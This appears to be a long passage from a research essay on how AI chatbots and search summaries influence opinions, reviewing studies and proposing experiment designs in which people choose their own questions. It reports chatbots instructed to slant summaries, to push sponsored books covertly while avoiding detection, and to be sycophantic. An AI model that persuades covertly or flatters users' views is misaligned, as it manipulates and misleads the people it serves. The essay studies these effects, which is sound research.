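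The news survey fits Converse's finding that people tend to have firmer opinions on subjects they raise themselves. Eighteen percent of the most intensive news consumers get news from chatbots weekly, compared with 7 percent of people who get news once a day. The figures for people on the far left and far right are 16 and 15 percent. Such people probably hold firm opinions on famous issues but may have none on a local ballot measure, so knowing who uses chatbots isn't enough to know how strong their prior opinions are on the questions they ask.

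The wording of a question gives a little more evidence of what the person already thinks. "What is covenant marriage?" suggests a weaker prior opinion than "Why is covenant marriage bad for women?" Most participants in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues began with the first kind of question, though they hadn't chosen the topic. Wording can still mislead, because an expert may ask a simple question to test the chatbot, and a beginner may repeat a loaded phrase heard from a friend.

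Logs also don't record what happens after a conversation ends. Anthropic points out that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. In 22 percent of the guidance conversations, people mentioned that they had also sought support elsewhere, such as from family or professionals, so Claude was one influence among several.

The samples have gaps as well. Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations, people who weren't logged in and people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. If users are more likely to delete conversations about sensitive matters, the shares for those matters are too low. Claude's users are a small and probably unusual group, so the half a percent for politics may not hold for other chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*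 (2026), 44 percent of American adults said they ever use ChatGPT and 6 percent said the same of Claude.

### How much of the question people chose

Experiments can measure what is missing from the logs, but those that resemble everyday use give participants only part of the choice they would normally have. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed people a page of search results about a health topic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, let people discuss economic and social decisions with a chatbot. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people picked a book to keep. Costello and colleagues (2024) asked people to name a conspiracy theory, and a chatbot then tried to talk them out of it.

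| Experiment | What participants chose | What the researchers chose |
|---|---|---|
| Search summaries (Xu and colleagues) | Only what to read on the page | The topic, the search query and the results |
| Decisions (Conlon and Schwardmann) | What to say after the opening message, and what to decide | The decision task |
| Book shopping (Salvi and colleagues) | What kind of book to look for, and which one to take | That they would look for a book |
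| Conspiracy dialogues (Costello and colleagues) | The belief to discuss | That the conversation would be about a conspiracy theory |

None of the four studies compares people who chose a question with people who had to discuss the same one, so we can't estimate the effect of choice from them. They do show how AI answers affect people in settings closer to ordinary use than a debate about the minimum wage.

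### Summaries above the search results

Many people will see AI answers without opening a chatbot. In a survey described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15 percent of respondents said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, while 62 percent said they would rely on Google Search, which puts an AI summary above some of its results.

Xu and colleagues tested AI summaries on search results pages in April 2025 with 2,004 American adults. Each person saw a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone assigned the same topic saw the same 12 results: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. About four fifths of participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

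The summary contained only information from the results below it, so any effect came from the slant in what it included. The control group got information on the same topic without that slant, as a test of everyday influence requires.

On a six-point scale, the benefit summary made attitudes 0.375 points more favourable than in the control group, and the harm summary made them 0.398 points less favourable. On a 0–100 scale, where each step equals 20 points, these effects are about 7.5 and 8 points, which puts the two summaries about 15 points apart. That is a large difference for a short text read once, though people gave their opinion straight afterwards.

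The summaries had smaller effects on what people intended to do. The harm summary clearly lowered intentions, such as drinking raw milk or eating modified food, by 0.35 points on the six-point scale, while the benefit summary had no clear effect. Views on policy followed the same pattern. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle had a modest effect on attitudes and no clear effect on intentions or policy views.

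The benefit summary had less effect on the attitudes of people who were more familiar with the topic. The effect fell by 0.19 points for each extra point of familiarity, measured on another six-point scale (p = 0.003). Familiarity made no clear difference to the harm summary's effect (p = 0.63). Xu and colleagues suggest that AI summaries may influence people most when they search for unfamiliar topics, but only the results for the benefit summary support this.

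The results for intentions show why the two summaries might differ. The coefficient for familiarity was −0.20 for the benefit summary and −0.11 for the harm summary (p = 0.10). Because the harm summary lowers intentions, its negative coefficient means that it had, if anything, more effect on familiar people. Both coefficients use the same control group, which could explain why they share a sign. If people who know about raw milk like it more than others do without a summary, the benefit summary has less room to raise their intentions and the harm summary has more room to lower them, even if they are as open to influence as anyone else.

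Comparing the two summaries directly avoids this problem. For intentions, the gap narrows by 0.09 points for each extra point of familiarity (0.20 − 0.11). A rough calculation from the p-values and group sizes gives a 95 percent confidence interval from a narrowing of 0.20 to a widening of 0.02. The average gap is 0.49 points, and a narrowing of 0.09 at each of the scale's five steps would total 0.45. The result is therefore compatible with familiarity accounting for almost all of the gap or none of it.

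The pattern is clearer for trust in AI. With each extra point of trust, the benefit summary raised intentions by another 0.22 points and the harm summary lowered them by another 0.16, so the gap between their effects widened by 0.38. A peculiarity of the control group couldn't produce these opposite shifts. Someone with weak prior views who distrusts AI may therefore change their intentions less than a better-informed person who trusts it.

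Participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page. Reading about raw milk for a few minutes can make people feel familiar with it, so the ratings may partly reflect the summary itself. Participants also didn't choose the query, "what should i know about raw milk?", and couldn't click on the results. In ordinary use, a sceptic might have typed a different query and got a different summary.

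### Choosing a book

In the shopping experiment, Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 frequent e-book readers browse a large catalogue of Kindle titles and choose one to receive. Some used an ordinary search page, while others told a chatbot what they wanted. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

For each participant, the researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". If sponsorship had no effect on choices, participants would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Random selection made the sponsored and unsponsored books equally attractive on average, so the researchers didn't need to ask people what they thought of books they had never heard of. This avoids the problem that weak prior opinions cause in opinion experiments.

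| How the sponsored books appeared | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| A chatbot tried to persuade people to take them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| A chatbot tried to persuade people without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

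*The detection score is the average share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored. It counts as zero for people who noticed no bias.*

The chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally led only slightly more people to choose them than the search page did, and the difference could be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share who chose sponsored books by 34 points. People were choosing for themselves in both cases, so choice or weak prior preferences alone don't explain the large effect. An experiment on everyday influence that uses a chatbot told to persuade could overestimate the influence of an ordinary answer several times over.

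However, a neutral description is a very mild kind of slant. The search summaries left out half the evidence and moved people without any instruction to persuade. A chatbot that described the drawbacks of only the unsponsored books might also move people, but the experiment didn't test this.

The share who picked a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with labels, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Its confidence interval, uncorrected for multiple comparisons, runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1. Labels may help a little, but they left most of the effect in place.

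Telling the chatbot to hide its intent reduced its persuasive advantage over the search page from 39 points to 18. Only 14.6 percent of people who used this version reported any bias. A company trying to avoid detection would evidently lose some influence but not all of it.

After choosing a book, participants could trade it for one dollar. About two thirds did, in roughly equal proportions whichever version they had used. Salvi and colleagues take the equal proportions as a sign that the persuaded participants were as convinced of their choice as anyone else. But the low price suggests that most people in every group had only a weak preference. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had used a chatbot that tried to persuade them, compared with 1 point in the search group.

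Shoppers lose nothing by choosing one unknown novel over another. The tenant could lose their flat because of how they vote, and they will hear other arguments before the election. The book experiment therefore shows how far an AI can steer people who have almost nothing to weigh against its recommendation. To study people with firmer preferences, researchers could ask shoppers beforehand whether they already have a title in mind, then give the chatbot the same chance to steer those who do and those who don't.

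### Following advice

Of the questions in the logs, requests for advice about one's own life are the ones people most clearly chose themselves. Anthropic cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, in which people usually followed the AI's advice, even when the stakes were high.

High adoption isn't the same as high influence. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether to apply for a new job, it tells all of them to apply, and 75 do. If 65 of them would have applied anyway, the advice changed what 10 people did. The adoption rate is 75 percent and the effect is 10 points. To find the effect, researchers need a comparison group that gets no advice, or gets advice that points the other way:

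influence = share who apply when told to − share who apply without that advice.

The gap between adoption rate and influence is especially large when people choose their own questions, because they often ask about something they already plan to do. A chatbot that infers the plan and endorses it will have a high adoption rate but may not change what anyone does. If it instead talks half of its users out of their plans, its adoption rate may be lower, but its influence is much greater.

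Experiments that only compare two chatbots have a similar limitation. Conlon and Schwardmann describe one in which Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot about past conflicts they'd had with others. Those whose chatbot was instructed to be agreeable were less willing to repair the relationship than those whose chatbot had the opposite instructions. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether the agreeable one made people less willing or the other made them more willing.

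### Sycophancy and slant

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree excessively with the user. A slanted chatbot favours rent control whoever is asking, while a sycophantic one favours it when the user is a tenant who seems to like it and opposes it when the user is a landlord who doesn't.

A small extension of the Bayesian formula shows what each does to opinions. Let e be the position that a balanced answer supports, b the slant, L the lean that the chatbot picks up from the user's words, and k how far the answer bends toward that lean. Then

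answer = e + b + k × (L − e),

new opinion = prior + w × (answer − prior),

where w is the weight the person gives the answer. It is close to 1 for a weak prior and close to 0 for a firm one. Take an opponent of rent control at 30 and a supporter at 70, who both state their view, with e = 50 and w = 0.5:

| Chatbot | Answers to the two people | Opinions afterwards | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
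| No conversation | None | 30 and 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Balanced (b = 0, k = 0) | 50 and 50 | 40 and 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Slanted (b = 20, k = 0) | 70 and 70 | 50 and 70 | 60 | 20 |
| Half sycophantic (b = 0, k = 0.5) | 40 and 60 | 35 and 65 | 50 | 30 |
| Fully sycophantic (b = 0, k = 1) | 30 and 70 | 30 and 70 | 50 | 40 |

Slant changes the average opinion but not the gap between the two sides, so an experiment that reports only the gap would miss it. Sycophancy does change the gap, but an experiment that reports only the average shift would miss it because its effects on the two sides cancel out. The half-sycophantic chatbot leans toward each person's opinion and still brings the two people closer together, because its answers are more moderate than the opinions they started with. In this model, a chatbot drives people apart only if k is above 1, which means it answers with a more extreme version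 of what they already think.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results fit this surprisingly well. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, or whether to support a public policy. People first said which way they leaned. Then they either decided without help, talked to a standard chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The researchers measured the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned one way and people who had leaned the other.

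The standard chatbot was already sycophantic. It gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. Yet it narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect on the gap, as one would expect if k were close to 1.

Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent expected the chatbot to drive the two sides further apart. It didn't, probably because people also learned something from the conversation. In tasks with a correct answer, they became more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, someone leaning toward a risky investment may hear mostly arguments in favour that they already know, along with one good objection they hadn't thought of.

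Participants had some say in when to use AI, though they didn't choose the decisions they faced. Before most decisions, they said whether they would rather discuss this one with a chatbot than a later one, and for a random 1 percent of participants, one of these answers was put into effect. Participants tended to want help with tasks where they later found it useful, and showed no preference for tasks where the chatbot moved people further apart. Choosing to consult an AI therefore wasn't associated with becoming more extreme, at least in this set of tasks.

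People may respond differently to chatbots on entrenched issues. Conlon and Schwardmann mention a study by Rathje and colleagues of four highly polarised political issues, in which standard chatbots had no effect. Versions instructed to be more or less sycophantic did sometimes change people's attitudes. In the formula, w is small on such issues, so the effect of a mild difference between answers would be hard to detect.

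What a sycophantic chatbot does to a weak prior depends on whether it has a lean to follow. If the tenant simply asks whether rent control works, there is no L, and a chatbot without slant gives the balanced answer whatever its tendency to flatter. The logs suggest that sycophancy does depend on users having a view. Anthropic found it in 18 percent of the guidance conversations in which people pushed back against Claude and in 9 percent of those in which they didn't. People with no opinion have little reason to push back. (An AI model made by Anthropic judged these conversations, so the percentages depend on what that model counts as excessive agreement.)

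However, the chatbot responds to the user's wording, which can suggest an opinion the user doesn't hold. Suppose the tenant has no view but repeats a friend's phrase and asks why rent control is such a disaster. The chatbot might infer a position of 20. If k is 0.5, its answer supports a position of 35 instead of 50, and the tenant, who has no view to weigh against it, ends up near 35 too. A landlord who really is at 20 and asks the same question gets the same answer but gives it little weight and stays close to 20. When the prior is weak, a sycophantic chatbot usually has less opinion to follow, but chance wording can then determine which opinion the person forms.

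The decision experiment can't test this possibility, because everybody had to state a leaning, even people who had none, and the chatbot received an opening message that depended on it. A proper test would randomly vary the wording of a question given to people with weak priors and check whether their opinions follow the wording.

### Firm beliefs that people name themselves

In the conspiracy dialogues, participants named the theory themselves, which makes the subject far more personal than a randomly assigned policy. They already believed the theory, so their choice reflected a strong opinion rather than a gap in their knowledge.

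Surveys before and after the conversation showed that belief fell. In related dialogues described in *Just the Facts*, the standard version reduced belief by about 11 points. People with firm beliefs can evidently still be persuaded, even on a subject they chose.

The simplest Bayesian account does not easily explain this, because it treats the chatbot's case as one more message to weigh against everything the person already believes. But a chatbot that knows what the person believes, and why, can also discredit the evidence behind the belief. Suppose a person has ten equally weighty pieces of evidence, one pointing to 10 on a 0–100 belief scale and nine pointing to 90. Their belief is the average, (10 + 9 × 90) / 10 = 82. One more message of the same weight pointing to 10 would lower it to about 75. If the chatbot instead discredits six of the nine pieces supporting the belief, it falls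 to (10 + 3 × 90) / 4 = 70. The person also becomes less sure, because they have less evidence left.

This explanation fits the finding that the effect of such dialogues depended heavily on facts and reasoned argument. It also suggests that firm opinions should be easiest to change when they rest on factual claims, such as what happened on a certain day, because a chatbot has much less to disprove when an opinion rests on values or party loyalty. How people respond to chatbots about conspiracy beliefs may therefore be a poor guide to how they respond on immigration, even if they hold both opinions with equal certainty.

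In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their analysis of the published transcripts from Costello and colleagues' dialogues. They found that resistance was central among the believers most invested in their theory. Several dismissed the chatbot as gullible instead of answering its arguments. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."

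A well-sourced reply is no evidence to such a person, because they expect a naive machine to trust official sources. In the Bayesian formula, the reply has almost no precision. Wardle and colleagues argue that experiments should measure how people picture the chatbot before they talk to it, since one person may take a reply as expert knowledge while another takes the same reply as a company script. Measuring this would also help researchers study self-chosen questions, because people who choose to use a chatbot probably trust it more than people whom a researcher pays to use one. In the Reuters Institute survey, 44 percent of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of everyone else.

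The chatbot that the recruited believers talked to was also instructed to change their minds. At home, a sycophantic chatbot might give them reasons to keep believing, especially if they ask for evidence that the theory is true.

All the participants had named their own theory, so who picked the subject can't explain why the most invested resisted more. Their resistance suggests that the strength of people's prior views matters even when they choose the question. But people can object to an argument and still move toward it, as opponents did in the disclosure experiment, so resistance in a transcript doesn't prove that an opinion stayed the same.

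## Running a test in which people choose the question

To learn whether choosing the question affects persuasion, researchers have to compare people who brought a question with people who were assigned the same one. None of the experiments described so far does that. Experimenters need to control what participants see, but people using AI at home choose the subject themselves. Researchers can get around this by letting participants choose the question and randomly assigning which side the AI's answer favors.

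### How free the choice is

The most controlled option is to assign a task that resembles everyday use. Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, asked some participants to imagine neighbours discussing interstate highways and to collect information from ChatGPT so they could join in. Researchers can prepare the attitude questions for such a task in advance, but because they choose the topic, the task can serve only as the assigned condition in a comparison with questions people choose.

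Letting people choose from a menu of questions gives them more say, and the instructions largely determine what kind of prior opinion they bring. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot persuades better when it secretly receives data on a person's heart rate and pupils. Its 24 participants rated 20 statements on subjects such as education and the cost of living, then picked four on which they held a clear position, and the chatbot argued the other side. Choosing this way suited the study's purpose, but it fills a sample with people who already have a view. Only three of the 96 conversations started from the neutral midpoint. A test of people with weak prior opinions needs a different instruction, such as "Pick the question you would most like answered".

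Letting people ask anything comes closest to ordinary use but causes the most trouble. Political questions are too rare in chatbot logs for researchers to wait for them, so they have to ask for "a question about public life that you would like answered". Some people will ask about plain facts, and others about matters where a slanted answer could hurt them. A workable rule is to accept a question if informed people disagree about the answer and a bad answer wouldn't put anyone in danger. Whoever applies the rule should do so before the random draw.

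It is probably best to start with a menu of 10 to 20 questions, because many participants will then choose each question. The menu should include obscure and local matters, and participants who choose "none of these" should be paid the same as everyone else. People in a city with several ballot measures a month away would be good participants, since some of them will want answers anyway. If the menu study finds an effect of choice, a smaller study can check whether the effect remains when participants can ask any question they like.

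### Recording the question and the interest in it

Participants should state their question before the computer assigns them to a group, so that the assignment can't influence what they ask. The researcher saves the exact wording and measures how strong each participant's opinion is before any part of an answer appears.

It also helps to know how much people want the answer. Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, measured something similar for political advertisements by asking people to name the smallest payment they would accept to watch one. The computer then drew a price at random. People who had asked for that price or less took part and received the price drawn, not the amount they had named. Asking for more than they needed therefore couldn't raise their payment and could lose them their place.

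In Srinivasan's experiment, an advertisement for gun control had little effect on average, but it led the people most willing to watch it to give the issue higher priority. When people choose their own question, the researcher could offer each of them either the answer or a ten-cent bonus, and the tenant would probably turn down the money.

### Randomising the slant

After each person chooses a question, researchers randomly assign which side the answer favours. For example, one tenant who asks about rent control might read an answer that makes a stronger case for it, while another reads one that makes a stronger case against it. This lets everyone keep their own question while making the two groups alike on average. Randomising the topic would take away the choice, and comparing people who chose different topics would mean comparing different kinds of people.

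Researchers should define an answer's slant by which side of the question it favors, not by how it compares with the person's opinion. Wei and colleagues had to leave three neutral conversations out of their analysis of attitude change because a person at the midpoint has no opposite side. An answer can lean for or against rent control whatever the reader thinks, so this definition keeps people with no view in the analysis.

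The two answers should be as similar as possible except for the side they favor. In *How Does Treatment Self-Selection Affect Inferences About Political Communication?*, Leeper (2016) wrote two short texts about a proposed renewable energy law, using nearly the same facts. In the supportive text, the law would raise monthly electricity bills by only about 1 percent, and in the critical one by as much as 4 percent. Pilot participants rated the two texts as about equally effective, at 5.08 and 4.97 on a seven-point scale.

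Researchers can't test answers in advance when participants type their own questions, but they can save every answer and ask raters who don't know the AI's instructions how far each one leans. The two versions of the AI should lean about equally far from a balanced answer. The raters should also compare answers to self-chosen and assigned questions, because a chatbot that adapts to an eager user may give that user a more slanted answer. Researchers would then mistake a difference in the AI's behaviour for a difference in how people respond.

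On some questions, the evidence is so one-sided that an AI could lean the other way only by misleading people. It's best to drop these before the draw, because otherwise the test measures slant on some questions and false claims on others.

### An outcome scale for an unforeseen question

When people can ask anything, the researcher has no attitude questions ready and has to build them while the participant waits.

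1. Before the draw, an AI model turns the question into a claim that people can agree or disagree with. "Does rent control work?" might become "Rent control leaves tenants better off overall".
2. The participant confirms that the claim covers what they want to know, or corrects it.
3. The model adds two or three related statements, at least one of which points the other way, such as "Rent control leads to fewer new homes".
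4. The participant rates the statements from 0 to 100, with "can't say" as an option, and rates them again at the end. A random part of the sample gives only the final ratings, to show whether the first ones affected the result.

The participant's confirmation matters because "work" could mean lower rents, fewer evictions or more housing. If the tenant wants to know about evictions and the scale measures views on rents, an answer could change the tenant's mind without changing the score. Questions with several options need more rewriting. "Who should I vote for in the school board election?" can become a comparison between two leading candidates, chosen before the draw.

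The researcher should then check the scale using people who didn't get a slanted answer. Their ratings of the statements should correlate once the reversed statements are reverse-scored, and should stay fairly stable over a week among people who are sure of their view. People who say they would vote for a measure should score higher than people who would vote against it. Blind raters should also agree on which end of the scale each slanted answer supports. The researcher should drop any claim that fails these checks before anyone looks at the persuasion effects.

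Another outcome works for any question and needs no scale. At the end, the researcher asks which side the person now favours and counts how often it is the side the computer drew, with an undecided person counting as half a match. If the answers have no influence, the match rate will average 50 percent, whatever the question and whatever people thought at the start. Suppose 70 percent favour rent control after an answer that leans for it, and 50 percent favour it and 50 percent oppose it after an answer that leans against it. The match rate is then (70 + 50) / 2 = 60 percent, and the gap in support between the two slants is 20 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues used the same idea in their book experiment when they drew the sponsored titles at random.

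### What the control group gets

Comparing two groups whose answers slant in opposite directions is enough to measure how far the direction of an answer moves people. Another group is needed as a baseline for the effect of each slant. As an invented example, suppose average support for rent control at the end is 66 after an answer that leans for it, 46 after one that leans against it, 58 after a balanced AI answer, 54 after a web search and 50 in a group given nothing.

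| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| For against opposite slant | 66 − 46 = 20 | The full influence of slant |
| For against balanced answer | 66 − 58 = 8 | What leaning for rent control adds to an ordinary answer |
| Balanced answer against opposite slant | 58 − 46 = 12 | What leaning the other way takes away |
| Balanced answer against web search | 58 − 54 = 4 | What changes when people ask an AI instead of searching |
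| Balanced answer against nothing | 58 − 50 = 8 | What people learn from a balanced answer |

If the only control group were shown no answer, the answer for rent control would appear to move people 16 points, but a balanced answer would have produced 8 of those points. The answer against rent control would appear to move people only 4 points, even though its effect compared with the balanced answer is 12 points. Mistakes of this kind are most likely when people have weak prior views.

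For a test of slant, the best third group is one that gets a balanced answer, although balance is a judgement that blind raters should check. A group that searches the web is better for measuring how public opinion would change if people asked chatbots instead of searching. Comparing that group with chatbot users changes the sources, the format and the time spent as well as the slant. Search pages may also include an AI summary, and researchers have to decide whether to hide it.

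If people say what they want to know and then get nothing, some will look up the answer on their phones and others will leave the study. The researcher can promise them a full answer after the last measurement and then ask whether they looked anything up in the meantime.

### Debriefing

The tenant chose their question and is going to vote, while a participant who was assigned covenant marriage may forget about it by the evening. Researchers who give the tenant a slanted answer should give them a better correction than a paragraph on the last page of the study.

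Right after the final measurement, researchers should reveal the slant, show both answers side by side and point out what each one left out. They can then ask for the person's opinion once more. If the debriefing works, the gap between the two groups should be close to zero. If the gap is still 5 points, the debriefing has failed and participants need a better one before they leave.

A follow-up weeks later is harder to combine with a quick correction, because the correction removes the effect the follow-up would measure. Researchers can justify delaying the correction only if nobody will act on the question in the meantime. In a study of ballot measures, they should correct people the same day, even though they then can't measure how long the effect lasts.

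Wei and colleagues kept to everyday opinions, avoided personalised advice about health, money or safety, and let people stop at any time. Similar limits would suit a test in which people choose their own questions. Warning people beforehand that answers may be one-sided is more honest, but it could make them harder to persuade, so every group should get the same warning.

### Combining choice with random assignment

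An experiment that gives everybody the same answer can badly misjudge its effect on the people who would have asked for it. Suppose 20 percent of people would choose to read an answer about rent control, and that it moves them 12 points. It would move the other 80 percent by only 2 points. If everyone has to read it, the average effect is

0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 points.

That is a third of the effect on the people who would read it in ordinary life.

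Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection*, proposed a way to recover both numbers. Researchers randomly divide people into a group that has to read the answer, a group that has to read something unrelated, and a group that can choose between the two. If average support is 50 after the unrelated text, it will be 54 in the group that has to read the answer. In the choice group it will be 52.4, because a fifth of its members move 12 points and the rest read the unrelated text. Then

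effect on choosers = (52.4 − 50) / 0.2 = 12,

effect on everyone else = (54 − 52.4) / 0.8 = 2.

The calculation requires only the share of would-be choosers in the two groups without a choice, without identifying who they are. Random assignment makes that share the same in every group on average.

Dividing by a small share also increases the standard error. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is about 0.9 points for the overall effect and 4.5 for the effect on choosers. The 95 percent confidence interval around the 12-point effect would run from about 3 to 21. *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, the guide to a software package for this design, shows the same problem in the original data on attack advertising. Among Republicans, the estimated effect on ratings of Barack Obama was −5.6 points overall, with a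 standard error of 5.1, and −9.5 points for those who would have chosen the treatment, with a standard error of 13.1.

Who counts as a chooser also depends on the alternative. Mildly curious people will pick rent control over filing cabinets, but if the alternative is a funny video, only people like the tenant will. Srinivasan shows that changing the alternative can reverse which group appears easier to persuade. Measuring interest separately for each participant avoids this problem. Under some simplifying assumptions, Srinivasan calculates that it also needs only a third as many people to compare high and low interest. However, people who ask for more than the price drawn can't take part, so the method provides no information about those least willing to.

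*Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* (Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2019) extended the design to more than two options. Participants first say which option they would choose. They then answer some unrelated questions, which make them less likely to repeat their first answer out of habit. Finally, a random draw decides whether they choose an option freely or are assigned one. The researchers tried this in 2014 with 3,023 Americans, using clips from two partisan news programmes and two entertainment shows.

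The simple formula fails when there are more than two options. Suppose the menu is rent control, a school tax and a new stadium. The average response among people assigned to read about rent control mixes those who would have chosen each of the three. The free-choice group shows how people who choose rent control respond to it. Subtracting their share from the average leaves the people who would have chosen the school tax or the stadium combined, and the choice data can't separate those two groups.

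Researchers can use the preferences people reported at the start to separate them, but only if those who say they would choose the stadium respond, on average, like those who really would. People often misjudge or misreport their preferences, so Knox and colleagues also calculate the widest range of effects that the data allow without this assumption. A researcher can also take a middle course and set a limit on how much error the reported preferences might introduce. Suppose a comparison based on those preferences gives an effect of 12 points on people who choose rent control. Their average view after reading about rent control can be measured directly in the free-choice group, so only their average after reading the other text is uncertain. If relying on reported preferences could make that second average wrong by up to 3 points, the effect is between 9 and 15 points, before allowing for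 sampling error.

### Testing the act of choosing

Both designs also assume that an answer has the same effect on a person whether they chose it or had to read it. Leeper states this assumption, and Knox and colleagues call it the absence of a design effect. It may be reasonable for research on television, but here it rules out part of what the test is about, since people might pay more attention to an answer, or trust it more, simply because they asked for it.

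Researchers can test the assumption with a small change to the menu. Each participant picks a favourite question and is then randomly placed in one of two groups. The first group is told, truthfully, that they will get their pick, and the second is told, also truthfully, that a computer will decide. The computer gives people in the second group their favourite half the time and another question from the menu the other half.

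| What happens | Question discussed |
|---|---|
| The person's choice counts | Their favourite |
| The computer decides | Their favourite, by luck |
| The computer decides | Another question on the menu |

If slant has a larger effect in the first row than in the second, the act of choosing matters, because the people and the questions are the same on average. If the effect is larger in the second row than in the third, it matters whether people get a question they care about. This second comparison has to weight the questions equally, because popular questions turn up more often as favourites. If the effect is the same in the first two rows, researchers can use the design by Gaines and Kuklinski with more confidence.

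### Chosen and unchosen emotional support

A recent set of studies comes close to this kind of test, though it concerns emotional support instead of opinions. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for five minutes of typed conversation, and participants knew which they were talking to. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The main analysis covers 944 people.

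Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it rated the conversation higher than those who got a human, by 0.72 points for empathy and 1.22 for satisfaction. People who had wanted a human but got the AI mostly rated it no higher than others rated their human partners. They were somewhat more satisfied, but this was clear only when the researchers combined the two experiments. An AI model rated the chatbot in the transcripts as equally empathic toward people who had chosen it and people who hadn't, so the difference probably came from how people experienced the replies.

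This is good evidence that an experiment with assigned partners can hide a large difference between people who would choose an AI and people who wouldn't. It is weaker evidence about the effect of choosing, because the draw determined people's partners but not their preferences, and people who preferred a human already expected much less emotional support from an AI. Nobody was guaranteed their choice, so the experiments can't compare people who got their favourite by choice with people who got it by luck.

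The conversations also changed which partner people wanted next. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1 percent said they would choose an AI for a future emotional conversation, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human. This shift appeared regardless of which partner people had first preferred. A test with several conversations per person should therefore record all the choices before the first conversation.

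Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people were to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them prompts on personal topics, prompts on other topics, or no set topic. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI, a human or both to discuss personal issues.

| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Change in points | Conversations mainly about emotional support |
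|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, assigned | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 | 43.1% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 | 9.6% |
| Not personal, assigned | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 | Almost none |

Willingness to choose a human fell by 10.3 points in the personal group and 5.4 points in the open-ended group. Only the drop in the personal group was statistically clear when compared with the non-personal group.

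Willingness to choose the AI rose almost as much with open-ended topics as with personal prompts, although a much smaller share of the open-ended conversations were about emotional support. Conversations may have more effect when people pick the subject. But the open-ended group also talked about different things, some of which may have made ChatGPT seem useful for personal matters without counting as emotional support. The trial would have needed another group, assigned the topics that open-ended participants had chosen, to separate the effect of choosing a topic from the effect of the topic itself.

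Another reason for caution is that the personal group began 11.4 points above the non-personal group, although random assignment should make the groups similar at the outset. If the three groups were about equal in size, a gap that large between two of them would arise by chance only about once in a thousand trials. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained in the final sample. People who disliked discussing personal matters with an AI may have dropped out when that became their daily task, which could explain the gap. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the initial preference, which helps, but people who stay may also be easier to persuade in ways that nobody measured.

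### A two-by-two test and its sample size

One design tests choice and prior strength together. Each participant writes down two public questions they want answered, one on which they have no settled view and one on which they are already fairly sure. They also rate some of the other participants' questions, so the researcher can find one on which they have a weak prior and one on which they have a firm one. The researcher then randomly picks which of these four questions they discuss and, separately, the AI's slant. Random assignment makes the people in the four groups alike on average. To make the chosen and assigned questions alike too, each question should sometimes go to its author and sometimes to another participant.

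With invented results, the gap between the two slants in each cell might be:

| | Firm prior | Weak prior |
|---|---|---|
| **Assigned question** | 6 | 14 |
| **Self-chosen question** | 9 | 23 |

The gap is 17 points wider for self-chosen questions with weak priors than for assigned questions with firm ones. Choice contributes 9 of these points (23 − 14) and prior strength contributes 8 (14 − 6). Choice adds 3 points when priors are firm and 9 when they are weak, for an average of 6. The interaction, which is the difference between those two effects, is also 6 points (9 − 3).

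The average effect and the interaction are the same size, but the interaction needs four times as many people. Call the total number of participants N and the standard deviation of final opinions σ, after adjusting for starting opinions. Each cell has N/4 people, and each slant within it has N/8, so the variance of the gap in one cell is

σ² / (N/8) + σ² / (N/8) = 16σ²/N.

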